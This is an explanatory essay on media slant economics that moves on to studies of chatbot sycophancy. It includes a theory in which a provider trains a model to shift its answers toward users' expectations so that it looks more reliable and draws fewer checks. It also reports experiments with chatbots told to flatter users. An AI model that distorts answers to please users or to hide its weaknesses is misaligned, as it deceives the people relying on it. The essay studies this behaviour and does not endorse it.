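MSNBC moved left from about 2006 as a business strategy, although in the model its audience would be largest near the centre. If a channel can move away from the centre for commercial reasons, the gap between its slant and the one that would maximise its audience is poor evidence of its owner's politics.

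The size of the gap is also uncertain. Judged by vocabulary alone, Fox was closer to the centre than the median Republican in Congress. The model multiplies the vocabulary scores by about 17 to match viewers' behaviour, and the estimate of how much Fox lost by taking its position depends on that factor.

Martin and Yurukoglu note that there are too few cable channels to test owners' influence statistically, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for newspapers. They decline to conclude that Fox's owners gave up profit to win Republican votes, but their result shows that trying to attract the largest possible audience cannot explain Fox's slant.

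### Stations that Sinclair bought

The Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has a reputation for conservative coverage, bought 14 local television stations from the Bonten Media Group in September 2017. Ten, in seven markets, produced their own news. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, compared these stations with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. They used software to sort transcripts of local news programmes by topic, then scored the segments on national politics for slant using an extension of Gentzkow and Shapiro's method.

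The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change at the stations that Sinclair bought and subtracts the change at their neighbours. This removes anything that affected the whole market, such as the hurricanes of that autumn or a shift in local opinion. It also removes lasting differences between the stations, such as an audience that was already more conservative. The method is valid only if the stations Sinclair bought would have changed in the same way as their neighbours without the sale. Before the sale, the two groups had followed similar trends.

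| Outcome | Change at neighbouring stations | Additional change at Sinclair's new stations |
|---|---|---|
| National politics, share of coverage | −1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Local politics, share of coverage | −0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Slant (higher is more conservative) | −0.021 | +0.023 |
| Households watching a news programme | +986 | −606 |

The increase in national politics is about a quarter of its average share of coverage. The shift in slant is small on the scale that political scientists use for members of Congress, which runs from −1 to 1, but it equals about one standard deviation among local stations. The first column shows that the neighbouring stations moved left that autumn while Sinclair's new stations stayed almost where they were. The evidence that Sinclair moved its new stations to the right therefore depends on assuming that they would otherwise have moved left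 too.

Sinclair had a financial reason to prefer national news, because it could produce a segment once and broadcast it in every market. Martin and McCrain looked for signs of this motive in the choice of topics. Coverage of foreign policy and of the scandals around President Trump rose by similar amounts, although an owner who wanted only to help Trump had reason to play down the scandals. Crime stories, which tend to help conservative politicians but need local reporters, did not increase. Cost savings therefore seem to explain part of the change, but they do not explain why the shared segments leaned right, since centrist segments would have been just as easy to share.

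The fall in audience was about 2.5% of a typical programme's viewers and was not statistically significant. Stations that Sinclair already owned had about 7,400 fewer households per programme than their local rivals, a gap of nearly 30%. Martin and McCrain suggest that viewers may take time to notice the changes, in which case the newly acquired stations would lose more viewers later.

Later evidence makes that less likely. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) studied 63 stations that Sinclair acquired in the 2010s and found no fall in news ratings. Their estimates rule out a loss of more than about 2.7%. They also found that Sinclair tended to buy stations whose news ratings were already somewhat low, which may account for some of the gap that Martin and McCrain observed.

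### Different owners, different changes

Any large company might have changed the stations as Sinclair did. To check, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues also examined 78 purchases by Nexstar and 75 by Gray, two broadcast groups of similar size. They measured local coverage by counting how often a newscast mentioned towns and cities in its own market, which was about 15 times on average. Mentions fell by 1.6 after a purchase by Sinclair, rose by 1.2 after a purchase by Nexstar, and did not change significantly after a purchase by Gray. Coverage of mayors and state legislators followed the same pattern.

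The three companies faced similar incentives but made different decisions. The study compared stations in the same market, so differences in local tastes cannot easily explain the results. Martin and colleagues conclude that who owns a station predicts changes in its content better than the owner's size does. They did not measure left–right slant, so their evidence is more about what stations cover than which side they take.

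Martin and colleagues suggest that Nexstar went the other way for commercial reasons, to attract viewers who care about local news and will put up with more advertising to get it. Advertising time during local news rose by 4.3% at Nexstar's new stations and by 6.4% at Sinclair's, so both companies sold more advertising while moving their coverage in opposite directions.

Evidence from newspapers is thinner. Allison Archer and Joshua Clinton (2018) studied the Wall Street Journal, which Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought in 2007. Compared with the New York Times, the Journal put much more political news on its front page after the sale, while the amount of politics on its opinion pages did not change. This shows that a new owner can change what a newspaper covers, but it does not show a change in slant. Murdoch may have wanted more political news to attract general readers.

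### Slant that spreads from one outlet to another

While Sinclair changed the content of its own stations, Fox News appears to have changed the content of newspapers it did not own. Widmer and colleagues found this using the same instrument, Fox's channel number, and 15.1 million articles from 718 local newspapers. Where the channel number raised Fox viewing by one standard deviation, the local newspaper was about half a standard deviation further to the right, or roughly a quarter of the difference between Fox and MSNBC.

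Fox could have affected the newspapers through demand, by persuading readers whom the newspapers then followed, or through supply, by persuading journalists, editors or owners. Widmer and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate the two, but they think the evidence favours demand. They found no effect on newspapers before 2005, and Fox's influence on voters also grew over time. In Martin and Yurukoglu's simulations, Fox added 0.46 points to the Republican vote share in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The newspapers also moved furthest in the counties where Fox had changed the most votes.

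Neither pattern rules out a supply explanation. The timing matches only loosely, since Fox had already shifted many votes by 2004, when the newspapers had not measurably changed. Local journalists also live in the same counties as their readers, so Fox may have persuaded both groups.

The effect was also about twice as large as one would expect if newspapers had only been following their readers. Widmer and colleagues calculated the expected shift, about 0.24 standard deviations, by combining the 6.34 points with Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimate of how closely newspapers follow local voters. The difference could reflect an effect on journalists or owners, but it could also be chance, because the margin of error around the measured effect includes 0.24.

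Widmer and colleagues also considered whether newspapers were copying Fox to save money. If so, the shift should have appeared mainly in national stories. But they found a similar shift in articles about local matters such as schools and hospitals, which Fox does not cover. Local articles make up 73% of the average newspaper's articles. Newspapers might also have shifted because they were competing with Fox for an audience, but the study found no effect of Fox on newspaper circulation.

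### Slant that begins with journalists or governments

Owners can also end up with slanted news that they did not ask for. The economist David Baron proposed in 2006 that some journalists will accept lower pay for the freedom to slant their stories, because they want influence or a more prominent career. An owner who cares only about profit will allow this if it saves more in wages than it loses in revenue when sceptical readers buy less.

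Gentzkow and Shapiro's comparison of newsroom pay with lost profit suggests that this bargain would rarely be profitable for American newspapers. It would more easily be profitable where audiences barely react. The bargain does not describe what happened at Sinclair, where the pressure came from above and some experienced news anchors resigned over it.

Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, also writing in 2006, explained how a government can keep bad news about itself out of the media. Suppose that an outlet would earn an extra profit of *a* if it were the only one to report a scandal. If the government has silenced all the other outlets, the last one can earn *a* by breaking the silence, so the government must offer it at least that much. The same is true of every outlet. With *n* independent outlets, the total cost is therefore at least

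*n* × *a*.

The payment can be a bribe, a favourable regulation or a government contract. The number of independent owners matters more than the number of titles, because a government that wins over one owner may silence all of that owner's outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no governor effect in their data, which fits a country where capture is expensive, but a measure of vocabulary would miss a story that newspapers never printed.

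### Conditions that give owners more influence

An owner has more influence over the public when people have few other sources of news. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated how far each cable channel could have swung the 2008 presidential vote by switching from the slant that most helped one party to the slant that most helped the other. They put the swing at 19 percentage points for CNN, 16 for Fox and 6 for MSNBC, and at 29 for a single owner of all three. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the 2.5 minutes of weekly viewing that channel numbers produced, so their relative sizes are more credible than their absolute sizes. In local television, a purchase usually changes only one of about four news stations in a market, and Martin and colleagues found no measurable effect of such purchases on what residents knew about their representative in Congress.

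Owners also have more scope to shape the news when the same content works in many markets. A local newspaper has to report on its own town, and little of that reporting is useful elsewhere. A national political segment costs little more to run on a hundred stations than on one, so the owner of a large group can save money and spread one point of view at the same time. Owners don't have to share content, though, as Nexstar's increase in local coverage shows.

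How much an owner loses by such a choice depends on how the audience reacts. The stations that Sinclair bought from Bonten moved by about one standard deviation relative to their neighbours and lost an estimated 2.5% of their viewers. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a shift that large would cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that television viewers are slower to leave than newspaper readers. Martin and colleagues offer several reasons. People may choose a station for its entertainment programmes and watch the news that comes with them, they may watch out of habit, and they may not notice a sale that leaves the familiar presenters in place.

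## Why people reward sources that agree with them

The newspaper and cable models in the previous sections both assume, without explaining why, that an outlet loses appeal as its slant moves away from its audience's politics. People may enjoy hearing that they are right. They may care only about accuracy but take agreement as a sign of it. Or they may check surprising answers more often than expected ones, which gives a source a reason not to surprise them.

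Usage data can't easily distinguish between the reasons people choose sources that agree with them. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people read on a news platform called NewsLens. On average, 36 of every 100 articles a partisan user opened came from politically sympathetic outlets, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones. This is a mild preference for like-minded news, and it could arise because readers enjoy sympathetic outlets more or because they trust them more.

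Whether agreement serves people depends partly on why they reward it. If a source stopped slanting its reports, people who had mistaken agreement for accuracy would be better informed and lose nothing, while people who enjoy agreement would lose that enjoyment.

### A taste for confirmation

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like news that fits their beliefs and shows how a newspaper can provide it without lying. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper could run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quote a gloomy economist and leave out the earlier rate. Another could run "Turnaround in Sight", quote a cheerful market strategist and mention only the small rise.

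In their model, the data show a value *d*, the paper adds a slant *s*, and the reader sees *n* = *d* + *s*. A reader who believes that the value is *b* gets

*U* = *ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*.

Here *ū* is the value of reading the news at all, and *P* is the price of the newspaper. *χ* sets how much the reader dislikes any slant, which makes the truth harder to work out. *φ* sets how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts *b*. If *φ* is zero, the reader wants only information, and the newspaper reports the data without slant.

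If *φ* is above zero, the paper pleases the reader most by choosing

*s* = [*φ* / (*χ* + *φ*)] × (*b* − *d*).

The report is then a compromise between the data and the belief. Suppose a reader believes the economy grew by 4%, but the data show 2%. If *φ* equals *χ*, the newspaper reports 3%, and if *φ* is three times *χ*, it reports 3.5%. The reader prefers a report that doesn't fully agree with their belief because even they dislike blatant distortion.

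Mullainathan and Shleifer note that slanting could hurt the newspaper instead of its readers, for example by damaging its reputation, and the results would be the same. A researcher who sees only the slant therefore can't tell whether it is the readers or the publisher who limits it.

When all readers share one belief, a second newspaper brings down the price but leaves the slant unchanged, because a less slanted paper would appeal less to every reader. When readers differ, competition can push papers to slant further than even their most extreme readers' beliefs. Suppose that beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A monopolist slants toward 0, the average belief, unless beliefs are so far apart that it gives up on some readers. Two competing papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5. A paper that moved toward the centre would win more readers, but the two papers would also become more alike and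 have to cut their prices. When they are less than 3 units apart, the loss from lower prices outweighs the gain in readers.

A careful reader of both newspapers can recover all the facts if the two slant in opposite directions, because they leave out different facts. If both slant the same way, the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints.

A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so each user is like a market of identical readers. The model therefore predicts that competition between chatbot providers would not reduce sycophancy. It also suggests that consulting a second chatbot is less useful than reading a second newspaper, because both chatbots slant their answers toward the same user's views.

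### Agreement as evidence of quality

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005; journal version 2006) explains slant without assuming that anyone likes it. In the paper's model, readers want only the truth but cannot directly observe how good a source is. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper is wrong.

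A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a new drug works. Half of all sources are excellent and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 75% of the time. An excellent source will report that the drug works with probability 0.70. An ordinary source that reports honestly will do so with probability

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60.

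By Bayes' rule, a report that the drug works raises the probability that the source is excellent from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 54%.

A report that the drug doesn't work lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 43%.

Ordinary sources are wrong more often than excellent ones. So if a reader's best guess is that a drug works, and a source says it doesn't, the reader is right to think the source is less likely to be excellent.

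An ordinary source that wants to look excellent therefore has a reason to slant its reports. If the reader never learns the truth, the source will report that the drug works as often as an excellent source would, which is 70% of the time. It can do this by reporting every positive finding honestly and reversing a quarter of its negative ones, since 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. A reader who expects this can no longer learn anything about the source's quality from whether its report is positive or negative. Slanting also lowers the accuracy of the reports slightly, from 75% to about 73.8%.

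The source ends up gaining nothing from slanting its reports, but it cannot become honest, because if readers expected honesty, it would gain by slanting again. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when excellent sources are rare, a rule that forced an ordinary source to report honestly could raise its profits without harming readers. If readers instead enjoyed having their views confirmed, such a rule would take that enjoyment away.

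In 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and "better done" when the results supported their own views. Researchers often cite this as evidence that people like having their views confirmed, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that people who only wanted the truth would give the same ratings. They make the same point about trust in the news. In one survey, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News said. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals.

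When the truth comes out quickly, a source that slants to look competent will stop if it is likely enough to be exposed, whereas one that slants because its readers enjoy it has no such reason to stop. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this with American football, where fans have strong feelings and soon learn the result. They compared predictions by the New York Times's sports editors from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked one local team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often. A newspaper that wanted to please local fans should have favoured both. The evidence is only suggestive, because writers at the Boston Globe did favour their local team more than the average team, and readers may want different things from sports predictions than from political news.

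The predictions about competition also differ. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival can expose a slanted report, so competition reduces slant as long as the outlets have different owners, since outlets with the same owner would confirm one another's reports. Consistent with this, they found that television news treated Bush and Gore more equally before the 2000 election in markets with more competition.

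A mixed audience can also discourage a newspaper from slanting its reports. If it has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers, any slant that improves its reputation with one group hurts its reputation with the other, so it gains nothing. A chatbot lacks this restraint because it can give each user the answer that user will find most credible.

### Small biases and misplaced trust

The reader in the drug example starts with a reasonable belief. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, consider people whose own reasoning is slightly biased, although they believe it is not. These people never learn the truth directly. They judge a source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning over many issues. In the simplest version of the model, their trust in the source settles at

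trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / reader's accuracy.

Accuracy is the correlation with the truth, and bias is the correlation with one political side's position, after allowing for the truth.

Suppose that a reader's own reasoning has an accuracy of only 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 earns a trust of 0.7, exactly what it deserves. A source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 in the reader's direction earns

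0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.75,

so the reader trusts the worse source more. A source that is just as accurate but biased in the opposite direction earns only 0.25.

The effect is large because the reader's own reasoning is unreliable and correlates only weakly with any source (0.14 with the neutral source and 0.15 with the like-minded one). The reader knows that even an excellent source would match such noisy reasoning only weakly, so they treat the tiny difference as strong evidence. If the reader's accuracy were 0.8, their trust in the like-minded source would be about 0.56, and they would rightly prefer the neutral one.

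Reading more widely may not help, because the reader judges every new source by the same faulty standard. People who are unsure how good their own reasoning is can also become overconfident in it. They believe they are unbiased, so when the reports they read closely match their views, the only explanation they can see is that their judgement is better than they had thought.

This model concerns political news, but the mechanism could be stronger for a sycophantic chatbot because its bias always favors the user's view. It would matter most on questions where users are poor judges and seldom learn the truth, as with many requests for personal advice.

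### An experiment on the two motives

Readers who leave a newspaper after it moves to the left may do so because they dislike its new slant or because they trust it less. To separate these motives in *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) told people exactly what a newspaper had left out, so everyone could see that the coverage was incomplete, whichever side it favoured.

Chopra and colleagues' first experiment used a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office on a plan to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The office estimated that the plan would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. The researchers told American voters both estimates, then described one article to a random half of them and the other to the rest.

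The second experiment was about a Republican health care plan, which the agency expected to leave over 20 million more people uninsured and to cut the deficit by more than $100 billion. The Herald had again published one article with both figures and one with a single figure, this time the number of uninsured. In both experiments, people could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the Herald's top articles on economic policy.

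About 5,000 people took part. The table shows how much the selective article changed the share who signed up, compared with the article that gave both figures.

| Voters | Article omitted the figure that helped Democrats | Article omitted the figure that helped Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | −8.6 points | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters | +0.5 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |

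These changes are large, since only 18.1% of Biden voters in the first experiment and 19.1% of Trump voters in the second signed up after hearing about the complete article. Both groups expected the newsletter to be less accurate after hearing about a selective article, so sign-ups should have fallen in all four cases if people cared only about accuracy. If they had cared only about confirmation, sign-ups should have risen when the omission helped their own side. Chopra and colleagues conclude that people care about both, and their model of the choice gives the two motives similar weight.

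The estimates of the two small changes are imprecise. The confidence interval for Biden voters in the second experiment includes a fall of 6.4 points, which would be a clear reaction to inaccuracy. The selective article there also lowered expected accuracy more among Trump voters (by 0.72 standard deviations) than among Biden voters (0.54), so part of the difference in sign-ups between the groups may reflect concern for accuracy. The first experiment is better evidence of a taste for confirmation because the gap between the groups is much larger.

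People might also have wanted a newspaper that picks out the facts most useful to them. When Chopra and colleagues asked, few gave this kind of reason, though people may not know or admit their real motives.

Participants in these experiments knew what the newspaper had omitted, but chatbot users usually don't know what an answer leaves out. This gives users more opportunity to mistake agreement for accuracy, and the equal weights may not apply to them.

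### When users check only the surprises

A provider may have a reason to supply agreement even if nobody rewards it directly. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers a provider that advertises how reliable its model is, for example on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about law or taxes doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable there, and the provider wants the user to believe it is, even when it isn't.

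The provider cannot consider each question as it arrives, but it can train the model to follow a rule for turning its own estimates into answers. In the theory, users know this rule but not whether the model is as reliable as advertised or weaker. They may check an answer, which reveals the truth.

Answers are numbers, and when the evidence differs from what the user expects, a reliable model's estimate moves further from that expectation than a less reliable model's does. Suppose a user expects 100 and the evidence points to 140. A model that gives its evidence a weight of 0.97 estimates 138.8, while one that gives it a weight of 0.3 estimates 112. An answer close to the user's expectation is therefore a sign of a less reliable model. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away.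 If the estimate is 112, an answer of 106 is sycophantic and an answer of 120 is exaggerated. The definition covers only substantive sycophancy.

The provider's loss of reputation has three parts:

loss = *mismatch* + *D*₀ × E[*α*] + E[*α* × (*answer* − *estimate*)²] / 2*v*.

*α* is the probability that the user checks a particular answer, and E is the average over all answers. *Mismatch* measures how much the distribution of the weaker model's answers differs from that of a model as reliable as advertised. It lowers the provider's reputation even if nobody checks, because too many answers near users' expectations show that the model is less reliable than advertised.

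The middle part is the loss from checks on honest answers. The weaker model's answers tend to be further from the truth, and *D*₀ is the average loss each time a user discovers this. The last part is the extra loss from distortion, since moving an answer away from the model's own estimate usually moves it away from the truth. *v* is the uncertainty that would remain with a model as reliable as advertised. A more reliable advertised model means a smaller *v*, which increases the loss from any distortion.

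Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest answers are never the provider's best choice, however users check them. If users check all answers at the same rate, the provider does best by multiplying every departure from the user's expectation by the same factor. This factor falls as users check more answers, but it is always above 1. With weights of 0.97 and 0.3, it is 1.80 if nobody checks, 1.19 if users check a quarter of answers, and 1.06 if they check every answer. The model's estimate of 112 then becomes an answer of about 122, 114 or 113, respectively.

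If users check surprising answers more often, the provider can reduce the middle part by keeping answers close to what users expect. If the chance of a check rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal rule is sycophantic for some answers. In an example from Cheng and Reshidi, that chance rises from zero for a fully expected answer to 25% for a very surprising one, and the model is sycophantic in about 85% of cases and exaggerates in the rest.

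Another theorem shows that, over any given range of answers where users are more likely to check more surprising ones, the model becomes sycophantic throughout if its advertised reliability is high enough. A small step toward the user's expectation reduces the chance of a check in proportion to the step, while the loss from distortion grows only with the square of the step. Some movement toward the user is therefore worthwhile, and when advertised reliability is very high, the mismatch matters too little to prevent it.

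Sycophancy should also vary by topic. It fades where the model is nearly as reliable as advertised, because the provider has little to hide. It also fades where the model knows almost nothing, because its honest estimates would all be close to users' expectations and the provider has to spread them out. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study that found models adopt a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Their theory could explain that, but so could several other explanations, such as that training corrects mistakes more easily in mathematics.

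### Why reputation can push in opposite directions

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a weak source improves its reputation by agreeing with the reader. In Cheng and Reshidi's model with even checking, it does so by exaggerating its disagreement. In both models, the weak source is copying a strong source, whose behavior depends on the kind of question.

When there are only two possible answers, a strong source gives the one the reader thinks more likely more often than a weak source does. In the drug example, the strong source did so 70% of the time and the weak source 60%, so a weak source that copies the strong one will agree with the reader more. When the answer is an estimate, a strong source moves further from the reader's expectation, and a weak source copies it by exaggerating. In that case, sycophancy needs another cause, such as uneven checking.

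Some questions people ask chatbots, such as "Was I wrong to get angry?", have two main answers, so concern for reputation could be enough to produce sycophancy. Others, such as how well intermittent fasting works (one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples), call for something closer to an estimate.

Cheng and Reshidi do not measure how users check answers, and checking the surprising ones is not always sensible. Someone who wants only an accurate estimate has less reason to check a bold answer, because it is more likely to come from a reliable model. Checking surprising answers makes sense when more is at stake in them, as it is for an employee who will be blamed only for mistakes that depart from normal practice. The theory also unrealistically assumes that users know the provider's rule for adjusting answers. It shows that sycophancy can arise without any reward for agreement, but not how much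 of the sycophancy in actual chatbots arises this way.

### Whether uneven checking is supply or demand

In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, users want a reliable assistant and have no preference for agreement. They leave when they become convinced that their assistant is worse than advertised. Yet their behaviour is one cause of the sycophancy, because they check some answers more often than others. If they checked all answers at the same rate, the provider would exaggerate instead.

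The provider's aims are also a cause of sycophancy. If the provider stopped trying to make the model look as reliable as advertised, it would no longer have a reason to make the model sycophantic, even if users kept checking in the same way. That is a supply effect under the earlier definition. A change in users' checking habits fits the definition of a demand effect less well, because their preferences stay the same.

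Uneven checking is therefore better classed as supply. The provider chooses both what to advertise and how to adjust the answers, and honesty would not be its best strategy however users checked them. By contrast, people who judge quality by agreement choose the agreeable source themselves, so their choices count as demand, though they might choose differently if they learned the truth before rating an answer.

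A researcher looking at usage data could easily classify uneven checking as demand. In the theory, the provider adjusts its answers to keep users for as long as possible. If the provider compared a sycophantic version with an honest one, the sycophantic version could keep more users simply because users caught fewer of its mistakes.

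## What users choose when they are offered more or less agreement

Experiments can measure users' tastes more directly than usage data can. Researchers can give similar people the same kind of question, vary how much a chatbot agrees with them, and ask which chatbot they would use again. The results so far seem to conflict. People discussing personal problems preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that was neutral or critical. But when people made economic decisions with help from two sycophantic chatbots, they slightly preferred the less sycophantic one.

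### Agreement or disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States on how people react when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel. Lead author Myra Cheng also led the ELEPHANT study.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from the Reddit forum. One poster had announced their wife's pregnancy at their brother's home three weeks after his wife had miscarried. The forum's readers had blamed all four posters, while GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or blamed the poster. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

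After these live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot said they were more likely to use it again than people who had talked to the critical one, by 0.61 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, and trusted its competence (0.43 points) and integrity (0.45 points) more. These are increases of roughly 8% to 13%, and the imagined quarrels produced similar increases. The sycophantic chatbot also left people feeling more in the right, by 1.03 points, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points.

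The alternative was harsh, which affects how much this result shows about demand. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. They also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a good case. The critical chatbot therefore probably judged some participants unfairly, and people can dislike unfairness without wanting flattery. This objection is weaker for the imagined quarrels, where people preferred the other reply even though the critical one matched the forum's verdict.

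None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also didn't include a chatbot that sympathised with the user while disagreeing about the quarrel, although *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, those models affirmed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. The live experiment therefore compared a chatbot close to current products with one that openly disapproved.

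Few participants seem to have noticed that the sycophantic chatbot was one-sided. In the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched participants' written comments for remarks that the chatbot was objective or unbiased. They found such remarks in 7% of comments on the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the theory that people mistake agreement for accuracy. It doesn't rule out that people like agreement for its own sake, since they may also give higher trust ratings to a chatbot because they like it.

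### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, meaning a gap of 49 percentage points. This is the most quoted figure from this research, but it describes chatbots rather than their users.

The figure appears to be the average of three results. On general advice questions, according to the counts in the preprint, models affirmed the user in 87% of cases and human advisers in 39%, a gap of 48 points and more than twice the human rate. On Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the human rate was zero by definition and the models' rate was 51%, so a ratio can't be calculated. On statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models' rate was 47%, and the researchers collected no human answers for comparison.

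These rates also leave out the answers that took no explicit side, which were the majority. Across all answers to the advice questions, the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% of cases and the human advisers in 12%. The models are still about twice as likely to affirm the user, but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13.

### Agreement or neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and then discuss it briefly with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one was neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o, which tends to validate users even without instructions, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers.

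When participants were asked which of the three chatbots they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%, so participants chose the sycophantic chatbot at least twice as often as the neutral one.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Ratings in a separate experiment with 391 people showed the same pattern. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognition of the user's strengths, but the difference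 in practical advice was only 0.07 and not significant.

These reasons suggest that many users like agreement for its own sake rather than because they think it is more accurate. In the last section's terms, this is closer to taste than to inference. But people do not always know why they prefer something, and feeling understood may persuade them that the chatbot has judged their situation correctly.

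Users also seem to prefer agreement in political conversations. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed gun control and other political issues with either sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that users rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again.

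### Where an ordinary chatbot falls

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, the psychologists Hall and Hart (2026) assigned 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular one with no special instructions. Lee (2026) summarises the results in a Korean essay, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "it is people who choose AI that agrees").

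People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that ordinary chatbots already provide much of the agreement that people enjoy in such conversations.

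Lee gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how similar the two chatbots were. If the groups were equal in size, each had 146 people, and a comparison of that size could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment also measured how much people felt they had learned, which may differ from how much they learned.

### Current agreement or more of it

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a typical amount of sycophancy with a larger amount. Each of the 1,510 participants, all American adults, made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. These were standard economics problems, such as choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, dividing money between savings and shares, or estimating a tax bill. Most of the decisions carried real payments.

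Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without help. For the rest, they talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before choosing. The baseline chatbot had instructions that imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Participants did not know which chatbot they had.

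Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy mainly by the share of a chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning. In an average conversation, this share was 62% for the baseline chatbot, about typical of the 102 other models they tested, and 77% for the more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot also flattered participants more and agreed with them more in all 30 tasks.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

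| Outcome | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of sycophancy are very small, much smaller than the effect of a newer model. The last sycophancy effect is not significant at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.1 points to a rise of about 0.1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that, for decisions like these, more sycophancy would not bring many people back, though only weak evidence that people dislike it.

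### Why sycophantic advice still narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their baseline chatbot brought people closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and the baseline chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as without any advice. However, 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed predicted that sycophantic advice would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

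Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose a chatbot's honest estimate of a tax bill is $8,000, but it shifts every answer by $500 toward what the user believes. It tells a user who thinks the bill is lower that it is $7,500, and a user who thinks the bill is higher that it is $8,500. If both users expect the $500 shift, they undo it and both arrive at $8,000.

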